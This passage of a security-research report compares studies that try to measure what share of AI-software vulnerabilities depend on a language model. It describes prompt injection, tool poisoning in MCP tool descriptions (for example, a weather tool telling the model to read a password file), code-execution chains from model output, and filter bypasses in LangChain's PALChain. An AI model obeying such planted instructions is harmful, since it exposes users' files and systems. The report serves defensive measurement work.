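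The 29 records leave out some prompt injections that have CVEs. LLMMathChain received its CVE in 2023, before CWE-1427 existed. According to the notes for CWE-1427, analysts might need another label for jailbreaks, or when a prompt includes material from an untrusted third party, as in indirect prompt injection. CWE-1427 is also a subtype of CWE-77, command injection. One copy of the EchoLeak record has that broader label, from which a reader can't tell that the command was an email written in English.

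Authorities also apply CWE-1427 inconsistently. In the trading program Vibe-Trading, an attacker could plant instructions in a web page, and the model would then issue commands that the program ran with full control of the machine. VulnCheck described this as indirect prompt injection and assigned it only CWE-1427, but the record for the similar flaw in Langroid lists code injection.

At least one of the 29 records probably doesn't involve an LLM. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for an installer flaw that allows "search order hijacking", in which a program loads an attacker's file because it looks in the wrong folder first. The usual label for such a flaw is CWE-427, so someone may have typed an extra digit. With so few records, one error changes the total by more than 3%.

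The habits of one organisation matter as well. VulnCheck assigned four of the nine most recent records in the listing.

### TrendAI's count

A broad definition of AI software gives far larger numbers. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counted 6,086 AI-related CVEs disclosed from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025. They searched a database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword, used an LLM to check the matches and sorted them into eight categories. AI-related CVEs rose by 34.6% from 2024 to 2025, while CVEs of all kinds rose by 17.9%.

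The yearly totals in the same report add up to 224,808 records for those eight years. AI-related CVEs made up 2.7% of that total, and 4.42% of the total for 2025. The database's 330,239 records evidently include others, so they are not the right denominator for this period.

| Category | CVEs | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
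| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% |

The category counts add up to 8,204 and the percentages to about 135% because a CVE can belong to several categories. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools. "AI model security" covers the software that serves and runs models, rather than model-specific flaws.

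Just over half of the total concerns graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run, and related hardware and software. These flaws are mainly memory errors in drivers and low-level libraries. Some let a program escape the container that is supposed to isolate it, which endangers anyone who shares the machine. But many GPU drivers run on computers that have no AI product, such as those used for games, and the same driver flaws exist there.

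Including GPU records makes model-specific flaws look rarer. If, hypothetically, 100 of the 6,086 CVEs were model-specific and all of them were in LLM tools, they would be 1.6% of the full count, 3.4% of the 2,959 records outside the GPU category and 8% of those for LLM tools and applications.

Under a very narrow definition, the result is the opposite, and every AI vulnerability of 2024 was model-specific. Fluency Security, a vendor, looked for CVEs that directly involved AI frameworks and their implementations and found only four for 2024, all of them prompt injection. Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 for the same year.

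Girnus and colleagues also rank the types of weakness, but only 664 of their records, or 11%, have CWE data. Cross-site scripting comes first with 62 records, followed by code injection with 45 and deserialization of untrusted data with 38. These 664 records don't look representative. About half of the full set concerns GPUs and related hardware, where memory errors dominate, but integer overflow is the only such error in the top ten, with 19 records. The ranking probably describes web-facing AI software better than it describes the whole set.

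Severity scores are also incomplete, covering only 3,257 of the 6,086 records. Of the scored records, 1,593 (48.9%) are high or critical, which is 26.2% of all records. One summary line in the report incorrectly gives 26.2% as the share of scored records.

### The TensorFlow audit

AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and from 0.98% to 2.42% of all CVEs. Girnus and colleagues call the rise artificial and attribute it to Google's systematic security audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. The audit may have found errors that had been in the code for a long time, so the rise does not necessarily mean that TensorFlow became less safe that year.

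The effect probably lasted beyond 2021. The report calls 2022 a return to normal, but the count rose slightly that year, to 569, and only the share of all CVEs fell. Elsewhere, Girnus and colleagues say that Google's audits drove the numbers for machine-learning frameworks through 2023.

A source code audit finds coding errors, so it raises the conventional and AI-component totals but not the model-specific total. If a hypothetical 10 of the 194 records in 2020 had been model-specific, their share would have been 5.2%. Adding 345 coding errors to those records the next year would have cut the share to 1.9%, even if no model had become safer.

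Prize money can direct attention in the same way. The hacking contest Pwn2Own introduced an AI infrastructure category in Berlin in 2025, and Girnus and colleagues expect this to lead to more findings in that kind of software. They also interpret the recent growth in flaws in LLM applications as a sign that attackers are targeting AI systems as they enter production. CVE records can't establish that, because only separate lists of exploited vulnerabilities record which flaws attackers have used.

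Girnus and colleagues forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, projecting from earlier growth and leaving out the partial data they had by late January. The forecast predates the surge in reports that participants described at the July forum, and the final number will also depend on how quickly overloaded authorities can process those reports. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security said at the forum that AI may speed up discovery, but people still have to review and coordinate a finding before it becomes a CVE.

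### GitHub's advisories under two schemes

Shifat and colleagues examined a smaller dataset more closely. They collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 by searching for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "model context protocol", and read the documentation of all 133 affected software packages. LLMs were the main purpose of 84 packages, which accounted for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools often used alongside LLMs, such as databases. The remaining 33 packages had little or no connection with LLMs, so their 35 advisories, 12% of the total, were false matches.

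Among the CWE categories in the full set, code injection appears 24 times, command injection and deserialization of untrusted data 22 times each, and operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting 19 times each. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, appears 18 times. The rest of the top ten are SQL injection and three kinds of flaw that let an attacker exhaust a system's resources.

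Neither CWE-1426 nor CWE-1427 is in the top ten, so each appeared at most 11 times. Shifat and colleagues found no new weakness classes partly because of the labels people choose. CWE does contain LLM-specific classes, but when an authority labels a prompt injection as command injection, the data don't count it under one of them.

For the second scheme, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories about LLM packages or related tools. Two of them independently assigned each advisory one or more categories from OWASP's 2025 list, then settled their differences by discussion. Cohen's kappa for the independent ratings was 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

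| OWASP category | Advisories | Most frequent CWE label |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None above 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocation of resources without limits (5) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
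| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Deserialization of untrusted data (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None above 3 |

The two sets of results are compatible, as one advisory illustrates. An attacker's prompt influences the values that the model gives to a tool, and the tool passes them unchecked to something that executes commands. The CWE label covers only that last step, so it gives no sign that a model was involved. The OWASP labels cover the route to it but don't identify the line of code to repair.

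The OWASP labels still don't measure model-specific flaws. Six of the supply chain pairings are with missing authentication, which an attacker can usually exploit without any model. A better rough measure is the number of advisories labelled as prompt injection, improper output handling or excessive agency, since all three by definition involve a model's input, output or powers. Those labels were applied 50 times, but many advisories have more than one. Subtracting the overlaps that Shifat and colleagues report leaves 29 advisories.

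The estimate is rough because the annotators were not applying the necessity rule. Some of the 29 advisories might not need the model, and some outside the group might. Still, "no new weakness class" is compatible with a model playing a part in more than a quarter of the sample. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) tries to separate conventional and model-specific vulnerabilities more directly by sorting CVEs into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI.

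Adding more CWE labels to a record wouldn't solve the problem. In November 2026, GitHub published a CVE for Lavish, an editor used with AI agents. Lavish ran a small server on the user's computer that didn't check who was sending it requests. A malicious website could use that server to read the user's files or to insert text into the instructions waiting for the user's agent. Only the second attack depends on a model. The record has four labels, including missing authentication and CWE-1427, but no field that connects a label to an outcome. An analyst could therefore count the flaw as conventional or model-specific, depending on which label they search for. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the July forum that CVE information should better capture how vulnerabilities combine.

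## Studies that classify disclosed vulnerabilities by hand

Several research groups have read disclosed vulnerabilities and judged whether AI played a distinctive part in each. They found AI-specific shares ranging from under 1% to 37%. Some of this spread comes from different definitions of "AI-specific", but more of it comes from which software and records the groups chose to study.

### Collecting the flaws

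*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, covers 529 flaws in 77 popular open-source projects. The researchers searched GitHub for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "agent", and kept projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), more than 30 issues and an update within the past year. They gathered reports about these projects from public databases, security companies and huntr, a bug bounty site for AI software. They dropped duplicates and anything older than ChatGPT, read the remaining 597 reports and kept 529.

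huntr supplied 348 of the 529 cases, or 66%. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicates from the other sources but none from huntr, so a flaw that was both on huntr and in a CVE database probably counts as a huntr case. Still, two thirds of the dataset passed through a single site, and that site's rules influence what bounty hunters look for.

Ma and colleagues, whose 2026 study supplied the definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, used huntr only to choose the software. They searched three public databases for flaws in all 230 open-source components that huntr listed as targets, and found 2,888 after merging duplicates. Huntr's list includes general machine-learning and computing frameworks as well as LLM tools, and the reviewers judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with LLMs.

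*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, began with 3,859 finished LLM applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and programs. The researchers listed every library these applications required, then every library those libraries required, and found 1,229 CVEs affecting them. They named the dataset LLMSCBench.

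This method picks up a lot of software that has little to do with AI. Pillow, which processes ordinary images, had 36 critical flaws, the most of any library in LLMSCBench. Some of the CVEs date from 2008. When Ma and colleagues reviewed the dataset for their later study, they found that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws needed an LLM in the attack.

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied a much narrower group of products, the 50 agent applications with the most GitHub stars out of 123 they had identified. They collected 221 flaws from the CVE database, the projects' security advisories and ordinary GitHub issues. They included issues because developers sometimes fix a flaw without anyone publishing a vulnerability record.

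Including GitHub issues can add many flaws to a study's count. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to models. Of these, 35 came from a public vulnerability database. The other 18, about a third, came from GitHub issues, and a search of CVE records had missed them.

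The missing records may include a disproportionate number of model-dependent flaws. Shen and colleagues quote a LlamaIndex developer who wrote that a feature like the library's, which turns questions into database commands, will always have exploits, and that SQL flaws in the project generally don't qualify for a bounty or a CVE. The flaw under discussion had a CVE, but a project with this policy is unlikely to request many more.

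### What the researchers counted as AI-specific

Wang and colleagues called a flaw LLM-specific if it arose from features particular to LLM systems, such as model files, prompt templates or generated output. By this definition, 431 of the 529 flaws (81.5%) were traditional and 98 (18.5%) were LLM-specific. The 98 include flaws of several kinds:

| Source of the flaw | Flaws | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
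| Loading model files, prompt templates, datasets and reference documents | 54 | AI-component |
| Using model output without checking it | 24 | Model-specific or mixed |
| Access control and unsafe components in LLM workflows | 16 | Conventional |
| Communication between machines that train a model together | 4 | AI-component |

In 28 of the 54 cases in the largest group, software loaded a model file unsafely, as in the Transformers flaw. In another seven, the attacker hid code in a prompt template. For example, LiteLLM, a library that gives developers one interface to many models, read a template from a configuration file and filled it in without checking it. A malicious template could run code on the server before any model had answered.

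Thirteen of the 16 workflow flaws are access-control errors. In Lunary, a tool for monitoring LLM applications, a user from one organisation could create, edit or delete prompts in another organisation's datasets. The same mistake can let a customer read a stranger's chat by changing a number in the request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are traditional but count them as LLM-specific because they now affect LLM workflows. This classification may help a company decide which systems to audit, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour created the risk.

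Only the 24 flaws involving unchecked output clearly needed a model to respond, and they make up 4.5% of the dataset. In 11 of them, a prompt injection led to code or command injection. Five led to SQL injection, four to file manipulation, three to cross-site scripting and one to forged requests from the server. Ten of the 54 loading flaws involve datasets or documents that a model might later read. If the model was necessary in all ten, the share would rise to 6.4%.

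To check that they labeled cases consistently, two of the researchers independently classified a tenth of them, and Cohen's kappa was 0.65. After the researchers clarified the guidelines, kappa rose to 0.91 on another tenth and stayed above 0.8 for the rest. High agreement only shows that both people applied the same definition, so they could agree perfectly that the Lunary flaw is LLM-specific if their definition included it.

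Shen and colleagues also used a broad definition. They sorted the flaws into 16 causes, based on where in the application each flaw occurred and how the attacker triggered it. They classified 82 flaws (37.1%) as agent-specific, meaning that exploiting them necessarily involved the LLM, the handling of prompts, or the component that retrieves documents for the model.

Three of the causes run directly through model output:

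- In 52 cases, the application passed the output to a tool without proper checks.
- In seven, the program that interpreted the output mishandled it.
- In three, a browser ran a malicious script that the model had written.

These add up to 62, or 28% of the 221 flaws. The agent-specific total of 82 evidently consists of these 62 plus 20 flaws in prompt handling, document retrieval and the LLM component. At least some of the 20 are ordinary coding errors. For example, a LangChain component that downloaded pages from a website's page list could loop endlessly if the list referred to itself. In LlamaIndex, a retrieval component inserted the search text directly into a database command, which is SQL injection.

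Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether the attack needed a model. In 20 of their 41 model-dependent cases, the software executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Seven cases involved generated database queries, and another seven involved an agent's actions or use of tools. The remaining seven arose when software displayed or interpreted the model's output.

The denominator is the weaker part of Ma and colleagues' result. They found 116 LLM-related flaws in 230 components, while Wang and colleagues found 529 flaws in only 77 projects. Wang's team counted any flaw in an LLM project, while Ma's team counted only flaws that were themselves related to LLMs. It is hard to tell where Ma's team drew that line. They counted the Open WebUI file-writing bug as LLM-related, and many of the 121 path-traversal flaws in Wang's dataset might qualify on the same grounds.

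The selection may also have been narrower because the team was building a test set for automatic repair tools. All 116 cases come with a known fix and working tests. A looser filter would have added mostly conventional flaws. For instance, if the reviewers had kept 529 flaws as LLM-related, the same 41 would have been 7.8% of the total instead of 35%.

### Flaws that an attacker can reach with or without a model

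Newer studies of MCP servers show that applying the necessity rule to the same code can produce different classifications. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched CVE records for "MCP" and the protocol's full name. Two thirds of the valid records used the abbreviation for something else, such as chip packaging. Further checks left 24 flaws, including seven command injections, five path traversals and four other flaws that allowed remote code execution. The researchers concluded that attackers could exploit the server-side flaws without involving an LLM.

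One of these flaws was in Anthropic's official server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server passed some of the values it received straight into Git commands, so an attacker could add their own instructions. According to He et al., the attacker could do this by controlling the program that sends requests to the server, or by using prompt injection to influence the values that a model sends.

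Ma's team listed a flaw in another MCP server, mcp-markdownify-server, as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, and gave it as an example of an attack that depends on the model choosing a tool or supplying values for it. The two teams examined different flaws in similar software and reached opposite conclusions about whether a model was necessary.

An attacker's route to a flaw can depend on how the server is installed. An outsider may have to go through the model if the server runs on a developer's laptop and accepts requests only from that developer's assistant, but can send the malicious values directly if the server is open to the network. A CVE record describes the code but usually not the installation, so analysts should either list flaws with both routes as a separate group or state which installation they assumed.

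Studies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, have a related problem. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories from January to April 2026 by the part of the system where the flaw lay. Of these, 121 were in the gateway, which authenticates and routes connections, and 119 were in the connections to messaging services. Only 11 (2.3%) were in the context window, which holds everything the model reads during a session.

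The share of attacks that needed a model may be higher than 2.3%. Another 185 flaws were in the tool interface, the filter that decides which commands the agent may run, and the container that isolates its actions. An attacker might have to manipulate the model before reaching some of these. If all 185 required this, the model-dependent share would be 42%. Counting flaws by location can't show how many did, so 42% is only an upper limit for these parts of the system.

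The mix also changed quickly, so a study's results depend on when it stopped collecting advisories. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command filter had the most flaws, with 24%. By mid-April it had fallen to third, with 16%, as people reported more flaws in the gateway and messaging connections.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined what OpenClaw's users and developers reported. From security-tagged GitHub issues and more than 25,000 Reddit posts, they kept 180 issues and 162 posts that described concrete concerns. They assigned 521 CWE labels to these reports, some of which received several. For example, one Reddit post described an exposed gateway, disabled isolation, unencrypted passwords and poor logging. They did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and their labels can't be converted into a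 share of vulnerabilities.

### The shares side by side

The table lists the main results from the lowest share to the highest. Percentages marked "calculated" are worked out from the studies' counts, and the others appear in the studies themselves.

| Dataset | Rule for the numerator | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSCBench libraries, reviewed by Ma and colleagues | Attack needs an LLM | 11 | 1,229 | 0.9% (calculated) |
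| Ma and colleagues, all flaws collected | Attack needs an LLM | 41 | 2,888 | 1.4% (calculated) |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Flaw is in the model's context window | 11 | 470 | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, narrow count | Software uses model output unchecked | 24 | 529 | 4.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, broad count | Flaw arises from features of LLM systems | 98 | 529 | 18.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, narrow count | Attack runs through model output | 62 | 221 | 28% (calculated) |
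| Shifat and colleagues | OWASP label for prompt injection, output handling or excessive agency | 29 | 100 | 29% (calculated) |
| Ma and colleagues, LLM-related flaws | Attack needs an LLM | 41 | 116 | 35% (calculated) |
| Shen and colleagues, broad count | Attack involves the LLM, prompt handling or retrieval | 82 | 221 | 37.1% |

Shifat and colleagues chose their 100 advisories at random from a set of 260, so the share in the full set is probably between 22% and 36%, if the labels are right. A margin of error would not account for the main uncertainties in the other rows, which concern how the researchers chose the software and defined the categories.

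The measured share of model-specific vulnerabilities depends more on which flaws are sampled than on how "model-specific" is defined. Changing the definition for the same set of flaws lowers the share from 18.5% to 4.5% in Wang's dataset and from 37% to 28% in Shen's. If a flaw counts only when the attack needs an LLM, the share is 0.9% for flaws in libraries used by Hugging Face applications, but 35% for flaws that reviewers had already judged to be LLM-related.

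The type of product matters too. Attacks through model output account for 4.5% of the flaws in Wang's dataset but 28% in Shen's, probably because Shen's team studied only agents, which let a model's output control tools. In Wang's dataset, agent frameworks had just 41 of the 529 flaws. Front ends and other applications had 210, and tools for logging and managing models had 124. These programs have accounts, files and databases to protect, whether or not a model is running.

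A rough calculation supports this explanation. If 28% of the 41 agent flaws in Wang's dataset ran through model output, as in Shen's, they would account for about 12 of the 24 output flaws, leaving 12 among the other 488 flaws, or about 2.5%. Both studies could be right if the share is far higher for agents than for other LLM software. The calculation doesn't prove the explanation, since researchers may also have looked harder for prompt injection in agents.

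In LLMSCBench, the model-dependent share also differs between layers of the same products. Besides the library CVEs, Ma, Quan and colleagues collected 50 problems that users had reported in the applications. About 37 were ordinary security or privacy problems, such as a new user of a chat application finding four conversations that belonged to other people. Four, or 8%, were prompt injection. The remaining nine or so were in categories that might or might not involve the model, so the model-dependent share was between 8% and 26%, compared with 0.9% for the libraries. These were user reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities, but they suggest that we can learn little about the code that connects a model to a product by counting library flaws.

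The studies aren't fully independent. Wang's, Shen's and Ma's datasets all contain flaws from LangChain and LlamaIndex, and huntr influenced two of the three. Adding their totals would count some flaws more than once. The studies mostly cover 2023 to 2025, so they may understate the model-dependent share in current products if agents have become more common.

### Severity and repair

Model-dependent flaws may make up a larger share of serious flaws than of all flaws. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 21 of the 41 model-dependent flaws (51.2%) were rated critical, meaning they had a CVSS score of at least 9. The study compares these 41 flaws with several sets of LLM-related flaws that didn't need a model and several sets of conventional software flaws.

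However, the paper's abstract and main text give different sizes for this gap. According to the abstract, the model-dependent group has 15.5% more critical flaws than the LLM-related group and 30.3% more than the conventional group. The main text gives 28.8% and 35.1%. If these are percentage points, about 36% of the LLM-related flaws were critical according to the abstract, but 22% according to the main text. The figure 15.5% also appears elsewhere in the paper as a difference in repair rates, so the abstract may contain a copying error. The direction of the difference is the same in both versions, but its size is unreliable.

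The sample is also small. With 21 critical flaws out of 41, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 66%, even if the 41 are typical of all such flaws. The abstract's figure of 36% for the LLM-related group is just outside that range.

The difference may come more from what the software can do than from the model. Nearly half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run generated code, and code injection is severe in any kind of software. In the dataset of Shen and colleagues, code injection flaws had the highest average score of any type, 9.24. Of the 24 MCP flaws that He and colleagues collected, 14 (58%) were critical, although the server flaws among them did not require a model. A better test would compare model-dependent code injection with conventional code injection.

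CVE rules may also raise the average, because model failures tend to get records only when they lead to something worse than an odd answer, such as running commands.

Model-dependent flaws also seem harder to fix. Shen and colleagues found that developers had tried to fix 159 of the 221 flaws, but 43 of these were still exploitable. Flaws in which the application passed model output to a tool made up 24 of the 43 failed fixes (56%) but only 24% of the dataset. These flaws are therefore likely to be a larger share of the flaws in running software than of the flaws disclosed.

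LangChain's PALChain component shows why repairs fail. It solved problems by running Python code that a model had written. After researchers showed that an attacker could use it to run system commands, the developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers got around the block, and did so again after the developers extended it. A LangChain developer eventually acknowledged that this kind of filtering could not guarantee safety, and the team moved the component into a separate package for experimental code.

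Ma and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested five automatic repair tools on their 116 flaws, using four language models, including GPT-5.2-Codex. On average, the tools correctly repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws, about 11 percentage points below the rate for the other LLM-related flaws. Human developers' fixes for the model-dependent flaws were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14 for the others.

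## Studies that test running applications

CVE records and bounty reports contain only flaws that someone found and chose to report. Researchers can avoid some of this selection bias by first choosing a group of applications and then testing all of them. They can then count flaws that an application's owner would never have published, and keep applications with no flaws in the denominator.

Testing has a different bias, because a tool finds only the kinds of flaw its makers built it to find. Comparing version numbers reveals outdated software, and sending malicious prompts reveals applications that act on them. Two teams with different tools can therefore get very different results for the same application without either being wrong.

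Researchers also tend to test the software they can get running. For *My Credentials, Please* (2026), researchers tried to start 7,222 open-source MCP servers. They succeeded with 86.3% of the servers written in Python but only 11.9% of those written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Python and JavaScript servers made up 97% of the remaining sample, so the study's flaw rates are weak evidence about servers in other languages.

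### A scan of 63,243 services

For *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues followed their hand-labelled dataset with a scan of the internet. It had four steps:

1. They selected the 233 flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. These affected 21 projects.
2. They identified a fingerprint for each project, such as a page title or icon, and looked it up in FOFA, a search engine for services connected to the internet. This produced 353,211 matches.
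3. They sent a web request to each address, and 63,243 services answered.
4. They found out which version each service was running and compared it with the versions that the CVE records list as affected.

Of the services that answered, 28,870 (45.6%) were running a version with at least one of the flaws. These services averaged 4.6 known flaws each, and about 71% of the matches involved flaws of high or critical severity.

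Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. Ollama runs models on the owner's machine, Open WebUI is a chat interface, and Dify is a platform for building LLM applications. The share of services that were vulnerable was 76% for Open WebUI but only 9% for Gradio, a toolkit for demonstrating models. The overall figure of 45.6% therefore depends heavily on how quickly the people running a few popular programs install updates.

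Version matching can't detect a model-specific flaw that nobody has recorded. Suppose two companies install the same version of Dify. One uses it to answer questions about the office canteen, and the other connects it to customer records and an email account. A document with hidden instructions could do serious damage only at the second company, but version matching would give the same result for both.

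The scan can count a model-specific flaw that already has a CVE, such as a library that runs whatever code a model writes. But it identifies such flaws from CVE records rather than by testing the model, so it has the same selection bias as those records. The same limit applies to *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which followed exposed Ollama servers over 362 days and catalogued 21 CVEs for the program.

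### Tools that look for model-dependent flaws

Other researchers have built tools to find flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. An early example is LLMSmith, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. In remote code execution (RCE), an attacker runs their own code on someone else's computer.

The team first searched the source code of 11 LLM frameworks for paths that led from a function developers use to one that executes code. They found 20 flaws, and developers confirmed 17 of them. According to the paper's list, an attacker could trigger all but three of the 20 with a prompt. Those three required a malicious file or a direct API request.

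LLMSmith attacked 51 applications. Of these, 24 were chosen because their source code used functions known to be vulnerable, and the other 27 were found mostly by searching app markets for similar descriptions. LLMSmith checked whether each application ran code or made up an answer, whether that code could reach the internet, and whether it could install a backdoor. The attacks worked on 17 applications (33%), with remote code execution in 16 and SQL injection in one. In 14 cases an attacker could take full control of the server.

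The team looked for applications likely to be vulnerable, so the 33% is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. The rate also depends on which failed attacks are counted. Of the 34 applications where the attack failed, about 13 malfunctioned during the test and 10 could not run code. Excluding those 23 would raise the success rate to 17 out of 28, or 61%.

Later tools automated more of the search. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which tests AI agents by fuzzing, meaning that it generates many inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. It looks for cases where a malicious prompt reaches a sensitive operation, and its discoveries have received 23 CVEs. The CVEs are good evidence that the flaws are real, but their number doesn't show how common such flaws are.

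*Autonomy Comes with Costs* gives a rate for a narrower problem, flaws that let a prompt drive an agent to use excessive computing resources. Its fuzzing tool, AgentDoS, writes such prompts in ordinary language. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 widely used open-source agents (80%). Fifteen CVEs have been assigned so far.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched source code for paths along which a prompt could influence a dangerous operation. It flagged paths across 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven flaws and fixed five, so at most 9% of the repositories had a confirmed flaw. Developer confirmation is in one respect a stricter test than a working attack, because developers have to reply and agree, and some may have done neither.

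A much looser test produced the highest rate. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that 31 of 36 real applications (86%) were susceptible to prompt injection. The attacks mainly let an attacker use the application's model for their own purposes or extract its hidden instructions. Many companies would not treat either outcome as a security vulnerability unless it also exposed data or gave the attacker access to something else.

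### Attack success rate, prevalence and share

None of these figures is the share of vulnerabilities that are model-specific. Three different measurements are easy to confuse:

- The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- Prevalence is the number of applications with at least one flaw of a given kind, divided by the number of applications tested.
- The share is the number of flaws of one kind divided by the number of flaws of all kinds.

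Suppose testers try 100 prompt injections on each of 20 assistants, and 40 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, an attack success rate of 2%. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, each assistant has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once. About 17 of the 20 assistants would be expected to fail, a prevalence of 85%. But if one assistant accounts for all 40 successes, the prevalence is 5%.

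To calculate a share, the testers also have to look for conventional flaws. Suppose they find 51 in the same assistants. If they count one injection flaw for each affected assistant, the model-specific share is 17 out of 68 (25%) in the first case and 1 out of 52 (2%) in the second, although the attack success rate is 2% in both.

Public red-teaming contests, in which many people try to make the same AI agents misbehave, often count successful attempts. That total depends on how persistent the contestants are and how often they reuse a trick that works. Organisers can calculate a rate per system by reporting the share of agents that failed at least once. But if contestants attack only the model, they will find only model-specific flaws, and the results can't show how many conventional flaws, such as missing access checks, the same products have.

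### MCP servers tested for both kinds of flaw

To measure the share, a study must search the same sample for both conventional and model-specific flaws. Studies of MCP servers come closest to doing this. Most of them treat tool poisoning as the main model-specific problem. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's plain-language description, which the model reads when deciding which tool to call. For example, the description of a weather tool might tell the model to read the user's password file first.

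*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers and tested the 583 that had at least ten GitHub stars. SonarQube, a general tool for finding errors in source code, found 277 vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%). Half of those 42 servers had exposed credentials, such as a key for a paid AI service written into the code.

The team looked for tool poisoning with a specialised scanner called mcp-scan. They had to install and configure each server to scan it, so they took a random sample of 83 and managed to scan 73. The scanner flagged potential tool poisoning in four of these (5.5%).

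If the same rate applied to all 583 servers, about 32 would have potential tool poisoning, compared with 42 that have conventional flaws, for a model-specific share of 43%. But four cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, which would put the share between 23% and 65%. Counting flaws instead of servers would give a share of 10%, based on 277 conventional flaws and assuming one poisoning flaw in each of the 32 servers.

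The mcp-scan tool also missed problems that the researchers noticed during installation. A server for Apple's Notes app needed access to the user's entire disk, and one for the Godot game engine automatically approved sensitive operations. Permissions like these could make a successful prompt injection much more harmful.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, used a single tool to look for both conventional and model-specific flaws. The tool identified 833 servers with vulnerable code and 18 with suspicious descriptions, so about 2% of the flagged servers had the model-specific problem.

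A newer study, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), found an even lower share. It scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for 31 patterns in eight classes, including tool poisoning. It flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%), mostly for accepting connections without authentication, and found no tool poisoning.

Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. Accuracy varied greatly by type. For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of 42 findings were real, which lowers the estimated prevalence from 9.6% to 6.8%. For command injection, only 7 of 42 were real, which lowers the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. Raw results from different scanners are therefore hard to compare. *My Credentials, Please* used a different analysis and flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers (66%) for potential vulnerabilities, more than four times Kraishan's raw rate.

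Finding no cases in 14,353 servers would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.03%. However, the scanner searched tool descriptions for poisoning, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. If those are the only repositories it could check, the upper limit is about 0.09%. That is still very low, but this limit applies only to openly worded instructions, because the scanner would miss disguised ones. None of the eight classes covers indirect prompt injection through content that a legitimate tool fetches.

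### Tests on live servers

Hasan's SonarQube scan and Kraishan's scan examined code without running it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, sent requests to live servers instead. In July 2026 Padilla found 640 MCP servers on the public internet and tested 414 of them with a tool called Corvus. The same server can appear in several rows of the results:

| Finding | Servers affected, out of 414 |
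|---|---|
| No OAuth, a standard system for authorising access | 380 |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Tool poisoning | 47 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Bypass of the rules for a tool's input | 31 |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 |
| Manipulation of resource addresses | 24 |
| Prompt injection through a tool's output | 22 |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 |
| Signs of supply chain problems | 14 |

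The rows add up to 655. Tool poisoning and prompt injection account for 69, or 11%. But a server without OAuth may still require a key or password, so the first row includes servers that aren't open to everyone. Without that row, the model-specific share is 69 out of 275, or 25%.

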